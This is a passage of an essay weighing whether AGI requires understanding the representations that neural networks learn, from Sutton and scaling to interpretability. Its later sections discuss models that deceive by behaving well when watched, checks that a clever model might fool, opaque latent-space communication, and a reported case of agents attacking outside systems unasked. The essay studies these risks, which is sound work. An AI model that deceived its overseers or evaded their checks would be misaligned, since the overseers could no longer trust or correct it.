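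The better reply is that the bitter lesson is about what people build into a system, and it gives no reason to think that studying what the system learns is a waste of time. A researcher could follow Sutton strictly, build in nothing about objects or space, and still look inside the trained network to find out why it had stopped improving. People also have to find the methods that let a system make discoveries. In the terms set out at the start, Sutton thinks people can ignore the contents of a mind, but he still wants them to find the general principles.

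The physicist Matthew Schwartz is more dismissive of looking inside neural networks. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), he uses the example of top quarks, unstable particles that physicists identify from the debris they leave. Networks that learn from simulated collisions identify top quarks much better than the traditional method, which looks for signs that theory predicts. Physicists can extract a few simple quantities from such a network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz thinks the network's power comes from the part that people cannot extract, and that this part will only grow.

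His example shows that builders can get better results than they can explain. It is weaker evidence about the future, partly because he measures progress by comparing a model's parameters with a brain's synapses. He also takes "understanding" to mean a short list of quantities a physicist would recognise. People might understand a network well enough to improve it without being able to reduce it to such a list.

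### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) took the bitter lesson to its conclusion in response to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had made 117 times larger than its predecessor. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. According to what Branwen calls the strong scaling hypothesis, once people have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data.

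He contrasts this with a weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind. It holds that researchers must find the right algorithm for each part of a mammalian brain, one at a time, before scaling them up. The weak version therefore requires much more human understanding.

Branwen explains why prediction might be enough by following a model through its training. The model's error is the average number of bits needed to correct its guess about each character, so lower is better.

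| Bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: it guesses at random |
| About 5 | Some letters, and spaces, are more common than others |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation works |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
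| About 0.7 | What people know, since this is roughly how well people do |

The later gains look tiny. Suppose a model has to choose between "he" and "she" for someone called Janelle, in a sentence of about 70 characters. Guessing at random adds 1 bit to its loss, or about 0.014 bits per character. Errors about cause and effect, or about whether a character in a story is still alive, are rarer and add even less on average. But a model that has already learned the easy things can improve only by avoiding these errors, and Branwen argues that it cannot avoid them all without understanding what the text is about.

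In response to the worry that a large model will memorise instead, Branwen argues that memorising is the simpler solution only while there is little to memorise. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries. The column method that children learn needs only 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and it also works for longer numbers. With enough examples of arithmetic in the data, the method takes less space to store than the sums.

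Branwen himself says this argument never quite convinced him. A model with a low enough error would have to be intelligent, but that does not show that training will produce such a model. The model might need more text than exists, use all its capacity on facts, or have an architecture that cannot learn abstraction. GPT-3 persuaded him because the improvement continued where he had expected it to slow. He also conceded that nobody, as far as he knew, could say what a larger model would learn, which leaves its developers more ignorant than the teacher Turing described.

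Training a neural network by gradient descent has taken far less computation than repeating evolution would. By Branwen's figure, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10^37 operations per second, sustained for a year, comes to about 3 × 10^44, which is 10^21 times as many. The comparison is too favorable to GPT-3, which was nowhere near a person's general ability and learned from text written by people, who were themselves products of evolution. Still, it shows that the amount of computation needed to repeat natural selection is not an objection to gradient descent.

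Some of what Branwen expected from scale has been slow to arrive. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022 and annotated in 2025, he predicted that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by adversarial examples, images with small changes chosen to mislead them. In the 2025 notes, he calls this "not yet proven". He also predicted that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, would emerge naturally in large models that continue to train while in use. He notes that research still supports this, but that nobody uses it in practice.

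Sutton has come to doubt that language models will reach general intelligence, in large part because they do not learn continually. He now thinks they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any system in it, so a system's picture of the world is always an approximation and needs constant updating. In a Shanghai speech reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026), Sutton said that language models have no goals and get no reward from the world, so they cannot judge whether what they do is good. He also said that the supply of high-quality human data was running out.

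These are criticisms of how people train language models, and Sutton does not ask anyone to find out what the models have learned. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", expects the main current route to AGI to fall short, and his remedy is a better way of learning. In July 2026 he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start a lab for AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His proposed design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), is an agent that sets its own sub-problems and learns a skill for solving each. In a second speech, he said that researchers should look for the basic principles of intelligence and leave the details to the agent (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). He thought AGI might be 5, 10 or 20 years away.

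### Building first and explaining later

The last argument is that engineers usually build things before anyone can explain them. It became famous through a quarrel at the main annual conference on neural networks in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, received an award for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier, and said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy.

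Rahimi credited alchemists with advances in metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, and he thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but not for systems that govern healthcare. He complained that people could not explain their own results. He described a team whose error rate rose from under 25% to almost 100% after someone changed how a piece of software rounded numbers. He also cited batch normalisation, a popular step that rescales the values inside a network and speeds up training. Its inventors had explained why it works, but Rahimi thought nobody had shown that the explanation was right. The following year Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues found that the explanation was mostly wrong, although batch normalisation continued to work.

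Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting. He replied that in the history of technology, "engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". His examples included the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane and radio. He also warned that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked, because the theory was lacking.

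The steam engine is his best example. In the engine that Thomas Newcomen built in 1712, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. In the 1760s James Watt found that most of the steam went to reheating the cylinder after each jet of water, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. Other engineers then raised the pressure. Thermodynamics took shape only around 1850, but by the 1830s the best pumping engines in Cornwall already did more than ten times as much work per bushel of coal as Newcomen's had.

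Yet the engineers had some understanding of their engines. Scientists had demonstrated the pressure of the atmosphere in the seventeenth century, although it is unclear how much of their work Newcomen knew. Watt made careful measurements of heat and steam. In the 1790s his firm had an instrument that traced the pressure inside a working cylinder, which it kept secret from competitors. The instrument gave engineers a kind of understanding that resembles interpretability more than thermodynamics, because it showed them what was happening inside a particular machine but gave them no general theory.

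What they could not know without the theory was how good an engine could get. Sadi Carnot worked that out in 1824:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

Both temperatures are in kelvin. An engine with steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C can turn at most 1 − 313/373, or 16%, of its heat into work, however well it is built. With steam at 180 °C the limit is 31%. Engineers had already found by trial that high-pressure steam was better, but Carnot's result explained why and showed how much more there was to gain. Rudolf Diesel started from this theory in designing his engine in the 1890s, though he had to depart from the ideal to make it run.

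Other cases are just as mixed.

| Technology | What people built before the theory | What waited for theory |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Newcomen's and Watt's engines, high-pressure steam | The limit on efficiency, Diesel's design |
| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 | Reliable calculation of a wing's lift and drag before anyone built it |
| Electricity | Batteries, motors, the telegraph | Radio |
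| Nuclear power | Nothing comparable | The first reactor, in 1942 |

The Wright brothers lacked a good theory of lift, but when the published figures proved unreliable, they built a wind tunnel and tested around 200 wing shapes. Whether theory came before an invention often depends on which theory one considers. LeCun lists radio because it came before information theory, which dates from 1948. But the theory that mattered for inventing radio was electromagnetism, which came earlier. James Clerk Maxwell published his equations in 1865, they implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, and Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in the late 1880s.

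The first transatlantic telegraph cable is a less encouraging precedent for anyone who expects to succeed by making a working system bigger. Telegraphs already worked well on land. The physicist William Thomson calculated that the delay in a long undersea cable grows with the square of its length, so a cable twenty times as long takes 400 times as long to respond. The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, disagreed, and tried to force signals through the 1858 cable with high voltages. It failed within weeks, though it was also a poor cable, so the high voltage may not have been the only cause. The 1866 cable, which had a thicker conductor and used Thomson's sensitive receiver, worked.

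Tomaso Poggio, who studies the theory of learning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has compared the present state of deep learning to the study of electricity between Volta and Maxwell. The comparison supports LeCun, because engineers worked productively without the full theory for 65 years after Alessandro Volta announced his battery in 1800. It also supports Rahimi, because nobody in 1840 could have arrived at radio by improving the telegraph without knowing that radio waves existed. AGI might be reachable by improving existing systems, as a better telegraph was, or it might require a theory we don't yet have, as radio did. The history of electricity doesn't settle which.

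Evolution produced general intelligence without understanding it, which refutes the claim that such understanding is necessary in principle. It does not refute the claim that understanding is necessary in practice, because evolution took a billion years of natural selection and developers are now using other methods.

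## The view that present training will stall without knowledge of representations

Developers now rely on gradient descent and scaling, which have so far kept producing more capable systems. On the practical reading, these methods will still stall short of AGI unless people find out what the networks have learned. The two most developed arguments for this view come from researchers who compared evolved networks with trained ones and from Goodfire, an interpretability company, but each argument supports only part of it.

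### Fractured and unified representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges representational optimism, the belief that good representations develop by themselves as developers add data and computation. Few people state this belief outright, but much of the case for scaling depends on it. Branwen's argument, for example, assumes that a model with a low enough error must have understood what the text is about. It is also hard to see how GPT-4 could do so much better than GPT-2 without representing the world better. Optimists may still want to look inside networks, but to explain or control them, not because they suspect that the representations are bad.

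Kumar and colleagues suspect that present training will stall without knowledge of representations. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce a fractured entangled representation (FER). "Fractured" means the network splits one concept into separate pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. "Entangled" means concepts that should be independent interfere with each other, as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the trees in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network represents each concept once and can vary it without changing the others.

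A face with two eyes shows the difference. Let x run from −1 at the left edge of a picture to 1 at the right edge. One network draws an eye wherever |x| is close to a = 0.5. Another draws an eye wherever x is close to b = 0.5 or c = −0.5. The pictures are identical, so both networks have the same error. But raising a to 0.6 moves both eyes outwards, while raising b to 0.6 moves only the right eye and makes the face lopsided. The second network is fractured, and if b also controlled the width of the mouth, the network would be entangled too.

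### The experiment with two skulls

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, picked one or more as parents, and received a new generation with small random changes. Users could also publish a picture for others to breed from. Users had no fixed target, so someone who started with an egg and got something like a teapot could continue breeding from the teapot.

A separate small network drew each picture. Its inputs were the position of one pixel (x, y and the distance from the centre), and its outputs were that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input it can receive. Kumar and colleagues compare it to all the answers a language model could give, rather than to a single image from an image generator. Researchers can view any hidden unit in the same way, by colouring each pixel according to how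 active the unit is there.

Some of the units compute symmetrical functions. One is 2e^(−x²) − 1, which is about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Anything later units compute from this value alone will look the same on the left as on the right.

The experiment went as follows:

1. Kumar and colleagues took a network that Picbreeder users had bred to draw a skull. Its wiring was irregular, and some connections skipped several layers.
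2. They rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that does the same computation, with extra units to copy values through the layers that the old connections had skipped. They needed this step because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train a network with the original wiring.
3. They kept the layered architecture, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the new network to draw the same skull. Each of the 100,000 training steps compared all 65,536 pixels with the target.
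4. They drew every hidden unit in both networks as a picture.
5. They varied the weights one at a time and watched what happened to the skull.

The trained network's skull was virtually indistinguishable from the original. The insides of the two networks were very different.

| | Bred on Picbreeder | Trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Appears in the early layers and persists | Appears only in the output |
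| Patterns in the hidden units | 24 distinct ones, some of them for the eyes, nose or mouth | Many more, often irregular and unlike a skull |
| Effect of changing one weight | Often orderly: one weight widens the mouth, another closes an eye | Distorts the skull and usually breaks its symmetry |

Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the bred apple network, varying one weight swings the stem from side to side and changes nothing else. In the trained network, the weights that change the size of the fruit also change the stem. Kumar and colleagues chose which of these weight sweeps to show in the paper, but they released all of them.

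Looking at single units could be misleading, because a concept may correspond to a combination of units, and a tidy network would then look messy when its units are drawn one at a time. Kumar and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis to find the combinations that account for most of the variation in a layer, and drew those. The trained network looked slightly tidier but still far less tidy than the bred one. They also changed whole groups of weights in random directions, which tests the network without assuming that any particular unit or combination matters. The bred network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its structure.

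The unusual mixture of functions in these networks does not seem to be the cause. When Kumar and colleagues trained standard networks with only ReLU units, the hidden units still showed skull shapes covered in fine irregular patterns, which cancelled out by the end of the network.

The comparison still favours the bred network somewhat. The layered architecture was made to fit the bred network, and many of its units only copy values forward. The trained network began with random weights, and nothing in its training encouraged idle units, so it was bound to show more patterns. These differences don't explain why those patterns were so rarely symmetrical.

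Gradient descent may not be the cause either. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder to reproduce some of its pictures as fixed targets, without people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that aiming straight at a target causes the problem. The skull's ancestors developed symmetry between the 20th and 36th iterations, and something like a face before the skull appeared, so the skull inherited both. Kumar and colleagues think language models may have a similar problem with order. A model is trained on calculus and arithmetic at the same time, and may learn a makeshift arithmetic just for calculus before its general arithmetic is ready.

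### From untidy representations to a stall

According to Kumar and colleagues, fractured entangled representation (FER) could damage generalisation, creativity and learning. A network can manage with a separate rule for each kind of case when examples are plentiful, but it needs a general principle when they are scarce. A network with fractured representations may apply that principle only in the contexts where it learned it. Because data is always scarce at the edge of human knowledge, AI would be weakest there, which is also where it could contribute most.

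Fractured representations, which store the same regularity in several separate places, hinder creativity because a new idea usually keeps most of the regularities of an old one and changes a few. A network that represents eye spacing with a single number can produce a face with wider-set eyes by changing that number, while most small changes to a fractured network produce an image that barely resembles a face. Fractured representations also hinder learning because the network has to learn the same improvement several times. For example, a better method of arithmetic that it picked up in calculus would not carry over to physics. This repetition would add up in a system that had to keep learning throughout its life.

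If this view is right, more of the same training would produce systems that pass tests but discover little. Kumar and colleagues compare two students who both do brilliantly in a mathematics olympiad, but only one of them goes on to do original work.

The experiment supports the argument about learning less than it seems to. The sweeps changed weights without regard to the consequences, but gradient descent changes them in ways that reduce the error. How much harm the fracture does therefore depends on how much the data leaves out. If somebody trained the fractured face on a full picture with wider-set eyes, b would rise and c would fall, and the face would be fine. The fracture would do harm only if the picture showed just the right half of the face, because b would then change and c would not, while the unified network would still move both eyes correctly.

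The link to creativity has a similar weakness. Large models usually produce new things by responding to new inputs, which change their internal activity rather than their weights. Earlier research on image generators found directions in that activity that correspond to meaningful changes in the picture. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such models still inherit the biases of their data and miss some regularities of real images.

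The domain is also a toy. A network trained to draw one skull sees every pixel in training and never has to generalise, so memorising the picture works. A language model is trained on far too much text to learn that way. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, and eventually trillions. The network might at some point unify what it had learned, or it might reduce its error by adding more fractures. They leave this experiment to future work, although it would be much more informative about large models than the single skull is.

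### Signs of fracture in language models

Most of the behavioural evidence for this view comes from old models. GPT-3 could add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it failed all three times with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets such sums right whatever the objects are. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but not the words in the same positions in a sentence. That test is not quite fair, because replacing the "I" in "I am" creates a grammatical reason to change the "am" as well. OpenAI's image generator could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one, which is better evidence because the model had the ability and failed to apply it to a different hand.

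Studies of the inside of networks give more direct evidence. A model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello learned to represent the state of the board, but it worked out that state with a large collection of narrow rules. One of them applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. A Claude model studied by Anthropic's researchers used an odd, though not obviously bad, method to add 36 and 59. One pathway used a rough rule for adding numbers near 40 and 50, another found the last digit, and the two together gave 95.

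Kumar and colleagues grant that such signs fade as models grow. They say this could be because the model has unified its knowledge, or because it has filled in the gaps while staying fractured. The skull shows that the second is possible, since a network can produce the right output everywhere from a fractured representation. This makes the hypothesis hard to test by behaviour, because a model's success doesn't usually count against it, even though failure counts for it. The exception is topics with little data, where the hypothesis predicts that models will do poorly. If they did well there, FER would be either absent or harmless.

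By November 2026 some of the same researchers described the evidence as mixed. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) note that language models represent counting, colours and the days of the week in regular geometric shapes, which suggests good representations. They also cite Dong and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones of thinly covered topics. They add that developers train each new generation on the tasks the previous one failed, which makes evidence of fractured representations harder to find.

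Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, got nearly the opposite result from the skull experiment. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running side by side. Each combination of the five outputs appeared as a single symbol, one of 432, and nothing told the network that the symbols had parts. Each process has three hidden dimensions, so the two obvious ways of keeping track of them differ greatly in size:

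all five together: 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions

each one separately: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, and the network represented the processes in nearly separate parts of that activity. When Shai and colleagues added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, the networks still tracked the processes separately early in training, and moved away from this only later in the noisier cases. They describe their work as a reason for representational optimism.

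The study used small networks and data that really did consist of neat parts, and it measured how the networks arranged information, not how they computed it. The Othello model suggests that a network can represent the board in an orderly way and still compute that representation with messy rules. Even so, the study is direct evidence that ordinary training does not always produce FER. Weaker evidence for the same conclusion comes from Quanta Magazine (2026), which reported that a few studies had found more similar representations in more powerful models than in weaker ones. Models with similar representations could share the same faults, but it would be surprising if they all developed the same disorder.

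### Whether anyone has to understand the representations

Even if FER is common in large models and will stop them short of AGI, people may not need to understand what the models have learned. Picbreeder's users produced well-organised networks without understanding their structure. They chose pictures they liked and never saw the hidden units.

Most of the remedies that Kumar and colleagues consider would not require understanding what a network has learned. These include teaching subjects in a better order, pruning surplus units, changing the architecture, and searching without a fixed goal.

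Researchers would struggle to tell which remedy had worked, because a network can have low error without having a good representation. This part of the argument is closest to the practical reading. Sheppard and colleagues want interpretability researchers to develop a normative theory for judging whether representations are good as well as describing them. They complain that researchers who cannot interpret a network tend to blame their tools and assume that it has learned something good but alien, when it may have learned only makeshift rules. Cammarata's contrary view, that networks are already fairly clean, would not settle this, because researchers can describe a representation clearly without knowing whether it is good.

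Sheppard and colleagues have already used what they saw in the bred networks to design a method that encourages regular patterns during training. This shows that knowledge of representations can help, but not that it is necessary.

### Intentional design

Goodfire wants to use knowledge of representations throughout training. Thomas McGrath, its chief scientist, argued for this in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). He compares training to open-loop control, in which a controller acts without measuring the result. A toaster on a timer works this way, while a thermostat checks the temperature and adjusts. Developers choose the data and the objective, train the model, test it, change something and train again. They can predict the overall error quite well, but McGrath argues that they cannot see what the model is learning in time to steer it.

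His main example is a text that does simple mathematics in the voice of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a small number of active features, which people or other models can label. It then scores each feature:

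score = average over the text of (activity of the feature × match between its direction and the gradient)

The match is the inner product of the two lists of numbers. Suppose a model has only two units and the update pushes their activity by (0.4, 0.3). The mathematics feature points along (1, 0) and the pirate feature along (0.6, 0.8), and each has an activity of 1. The scores are then 0.4 for mathematics and 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48 for pirate speech. In Goodfire's real example, the update also strengthened features for an encouraging tone and for sentences that begin with "So".

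A developer could then keep the mathematics direction and discard the pirate direction. Subtracting the pirate direction does not work, because the model learns the same thing another way. Subtraction can also remove some of the mathematics, because the two directions overlap. In the two-unit example, it would reduce the mathematics score from 0.4 to about 0.11. McGrath says that better algorithms exist, and that a language model with a written set of principles could eventually choose what to learn from every example. He also wants people to give feedback in sentences, which carry far more information than a single reward. Turing wanted his child machine's teacher to use language for much the same reason.

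McGrath thinks Goodfire's method is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson, because it would add computation to backpropagation, a very general method, rather than write human knowledge into the network. This is partly convincing, because selecting from what a network learns from data is different from building in what people know. But the selection depends on labels that people can understand, so a careful selector might discard a useful feature that has no obvious label. The method would then be limited by human concepts, much as Sutton warned.

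The proposal also needs a network with a separate feature for each behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues say training rarely produces. A developer can find and suppress a single feature for pirate speech, but if the model has twenty fragments, each mixed up with something else, there may be no clean part to remove. McGrath admits that present tools handle only fairly simple behaviours, that they work poorly on curved structures in a network's activity, and that their labels may go out of date as training changes the model. He also grants that developers could solve the pirate example in other ways, such as writing the same solutions in plain English.

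McGrath compares the change he expects to the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering. Farmers greatly improved their crops over thousands of years without knowing about genes, so the comparison suggests that understanding gives people more control, not that progress stops without it. He also says Goodfire is not trying to build a general superintelligence, and he never argues in the essay that scaling will fall short of one.

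Goodfire's description of itself goes further, calling today's approach "fundamentally limited" and saying that progress in every engineering discipline has depended on fundamental science. The steam engine improved more than tenfold before thermodynamics existed, which is hard to reconcile with that history. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in this view, since its business depends on developers deciding that they need interpretability. The view could still be right, but the company's results, including early work on reducing hallucinations, are better evidence for it than the company's account of history.

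### Making more use of latent space

Some researchers expect progress to come from latent space without people having to understand it first. Yu and colleagues present latent space as a general basis for "next-generation intelligence". Many language models reason by writing out intermediate steps, which requires converting their internal activations into words and back at every step. Yu and colleagues describe systems in which models reason, and sometimes communicate with each other, using activations instead.

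Activations could carry more information than words. One choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 words or word pieces carries at most log2(100,000), or about 17 bits. A list of 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits, although a model would effectively use far fewer. The drawback is that people can't read a list of activations as they can a written chain of reasoning.

This gives the practical reading little support. Yu and colleagues agree that internal representations matter, but the designs they survey, if they succeed, would make systems more capable by making them harder for people to understand.

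### How LeCun and Sutskever differ

Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever also doubt that continuing with present training methods will produce AGI, but neither says that the missing ideas must come from studying what trained networks have learned.

LeCun's best-known argument concerns the way language models produce text one piece at a time. In talks from 2023, he reasoned that if each piece has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n pieces stays correct is

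(1 − e)^n

If each piece of an answer has a 1% chance of error, the chance of no errors is 37% for 100 pieces and less than 1% for 500. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. The second assumption is false for a model that can notice and correct its mistakes, so the calculation is a weak reason to expect present training to stall.

LeCun's broader complaint is that text is a poor way to learn how the physical world works. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system with a world model that predicts representations instead of raw data, because predicting every pixel of a video requires modeling unimportant details such as the movement of leaves. The system encodes the present scene and a later one, and learns to predict the second encoding from the first. If every scene had the same encoding, the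 predictions would be perfect but useless, so the training must also keep the encodings informative. The designer requires the representations to be predictable and informative, but their content is learned in training. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds systems of this kind. Like Ma and colleagues, he wants better principles, and his plan does not depend on anyone decoding the learned representations.

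Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, did as much as anyone to make scaling work. In a talk in December 2024, he said that pre-training as people knew it would end because the supply of data was not growing along with computing power. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform what models can do.

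His diagnosis is close to that of Kumar and colleagues. He thinks models generalise much worse than people do, and he also compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100. He expected the second to have the better career and thought models resembled the first. But he did not attribute the problem to fractured representations. He said he had ideas about how to make models generalise better, but declined to describe them. Looking inside trained networks might help researchers find such an idea, but they could also find one by trying new training methods on small models and measuring how well they generalise. Engineers arrived at the transformer in roughly this way.

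## The view that understanding is needed for safety, not for capability

Many of the people who most want to understand neural networks do not think AGI depends on that understanding. They worry because they expect developers to reach AGI whether or not anyone can explain how it works. In their view, people need to understand neural networks before AGI arrives so that they can tell whether it is safe.

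There can only be a race between the two if AGI might come first. On the in-principle reading it can't, so nobody would need to hurry. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of disaster is 20% if AGI arrives before people understand it and 5% if it arrives afterwards:

overall risk = P(AGI first) × 20% + P(understanding first) × 5%

With a 70% chance that AGI comes before understanding, the risk is 15.5%. Faster interpretability research that cut this chance to 50% would lower the risk to 12.5%. On the in-principle reading, this chance is zero, so the risk is 5% however fast the research goes. The research is also less urgent if the practical reading is right, because present models would then stall, leaving much more time.

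### Amodei's race

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for hurrying interpretability research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought that nobody could stop progress in AI but that people could still influence the order in which things happen. He wanted interpretability to succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful, and considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

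Deception is Amodei's clearest example. Developers find most faults by watching what a model does, but a deceptive model would behave well whenever it thought someone was watching. He compares testing for deception this way to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's internals that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses in its safeguards. Developers would treat any problems the scan revealed, then scan again.

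He adds that developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the scan's results. A model that learned to look healthy on the scan might not be healthy, and the developers would have lost their independent check. This caution is hard to reconcile with Goodfire's intentional design, which would use interpretability to steer training.

Amodei had some evidence that such a scan could work. In one exercise, a team gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the teams knew there was a fault to find, which nobody knows about a new model. The tools were also far from complete. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, while Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

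His forecasts suggested that interpretability would not be ready before powerful AI arrived. He thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI, could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would "bet strongly" on an MRI for AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. If powerful AI arrived by the end of 2027 and the MRI in 2030 or later, the gap would be at least two years. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, but they could use only some of it for interpretability, which would not quite close even a two-year gap. He thought partial progress would still be useful, because each advance helps developers find more problems. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

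By late 2026 the first forecast had moved slightly later. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as computing power increases, held for another year or two, which would put its arrival in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the company's GPT-6 Astra could already qualify as AGI, as VandeHei and Allen reported. Anthropic's interpretability team had turned away from full explanation, which makes the 2027 goal look ambitious and gives no reason to move the 2030s date earlier.

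Amodei's response to the gap has changed. In 2025 he was "quite skeptical" that even companies in democratic countries could slow down, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so its progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He thought even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

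### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would not build it at all

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a much bleaker conclusion from the same lack of understanding. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and "the present understanding of AI", everyone on Earth will die. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, one of the core dangers they see is that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". In *Resources for Chapter 2*, which accompanies the book, they write that AIs differ from handcrafted software and violate many assumptions people usually make about human inventions.

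The argument that AI systems are dangerous because they are "grown" depends on the fact that training selects networks only by their outputs. Networks with very different internals can produce the same outputs, as the two skull networks showed. A system could therefore behave well throughout training while pursuing something its developers never intended. They might find out only when it met an unfamiliar situation or had enough power to stop behaving well.

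Yudkowsky once thought that any working mind was a tiny target to hit. He now seems to think this only of safe minds, which is a better argument. Training can find capable systems by measuring their errors, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a system's goals are good, because a deceptive system and an honest one can give the same answers.

Still, developers' inability to rule out disaster does not make disaster nearly certain. People bred friendly dogs without knowing how a dog's brain works. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that dogs cannot outwit their breeders, who also had many generations to correct their mistakes. That is a good reason for caution, but their near-certainty also depends on the claim that almost any goal training might plausibly produce would be fatal in a superintelligence.

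Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people can build dangerous systems without understanding them, but they disagree about whether people can learn enough in time. Amodei wants to speed up interpretability and slow down AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide.

### How much interpretability can deliver

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability will provide the assurance Amodei wants. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which Nanda wrote in a personal capacity in May 2025, says that he once believed interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He argues that people who believe this hold other methods to a standard that interpretability does not meet either.

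One difficulty is that researchers can find evidence that a model is deceptive but can't easily rule deception out, because they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether ruling it out would require understanding 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. One reader replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run just that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another answered that existing explanations accounted for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they tried to explain. Interpretability is nowhere near being able to do what the first reader proposed.

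Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods, many of them "black-box" methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Developers can have a second model read the first one's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They can also question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies in their answers, or put the model in situations designed to tempt it to misbehave.

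Suppose black-box tests and an inspection of the internals each miss one dangerous model in five. Together they miss one in 25 if their misses are unrelated, but the second check adds nothing if both miss the same models. Nanda values interpretability partly because he expects its mistakes to differ from those of other methods. But he suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Reaching that level would take five checks of this quality with unrelated misses. A model clever enough to fool one check might well fool several, so their misses are probably related.

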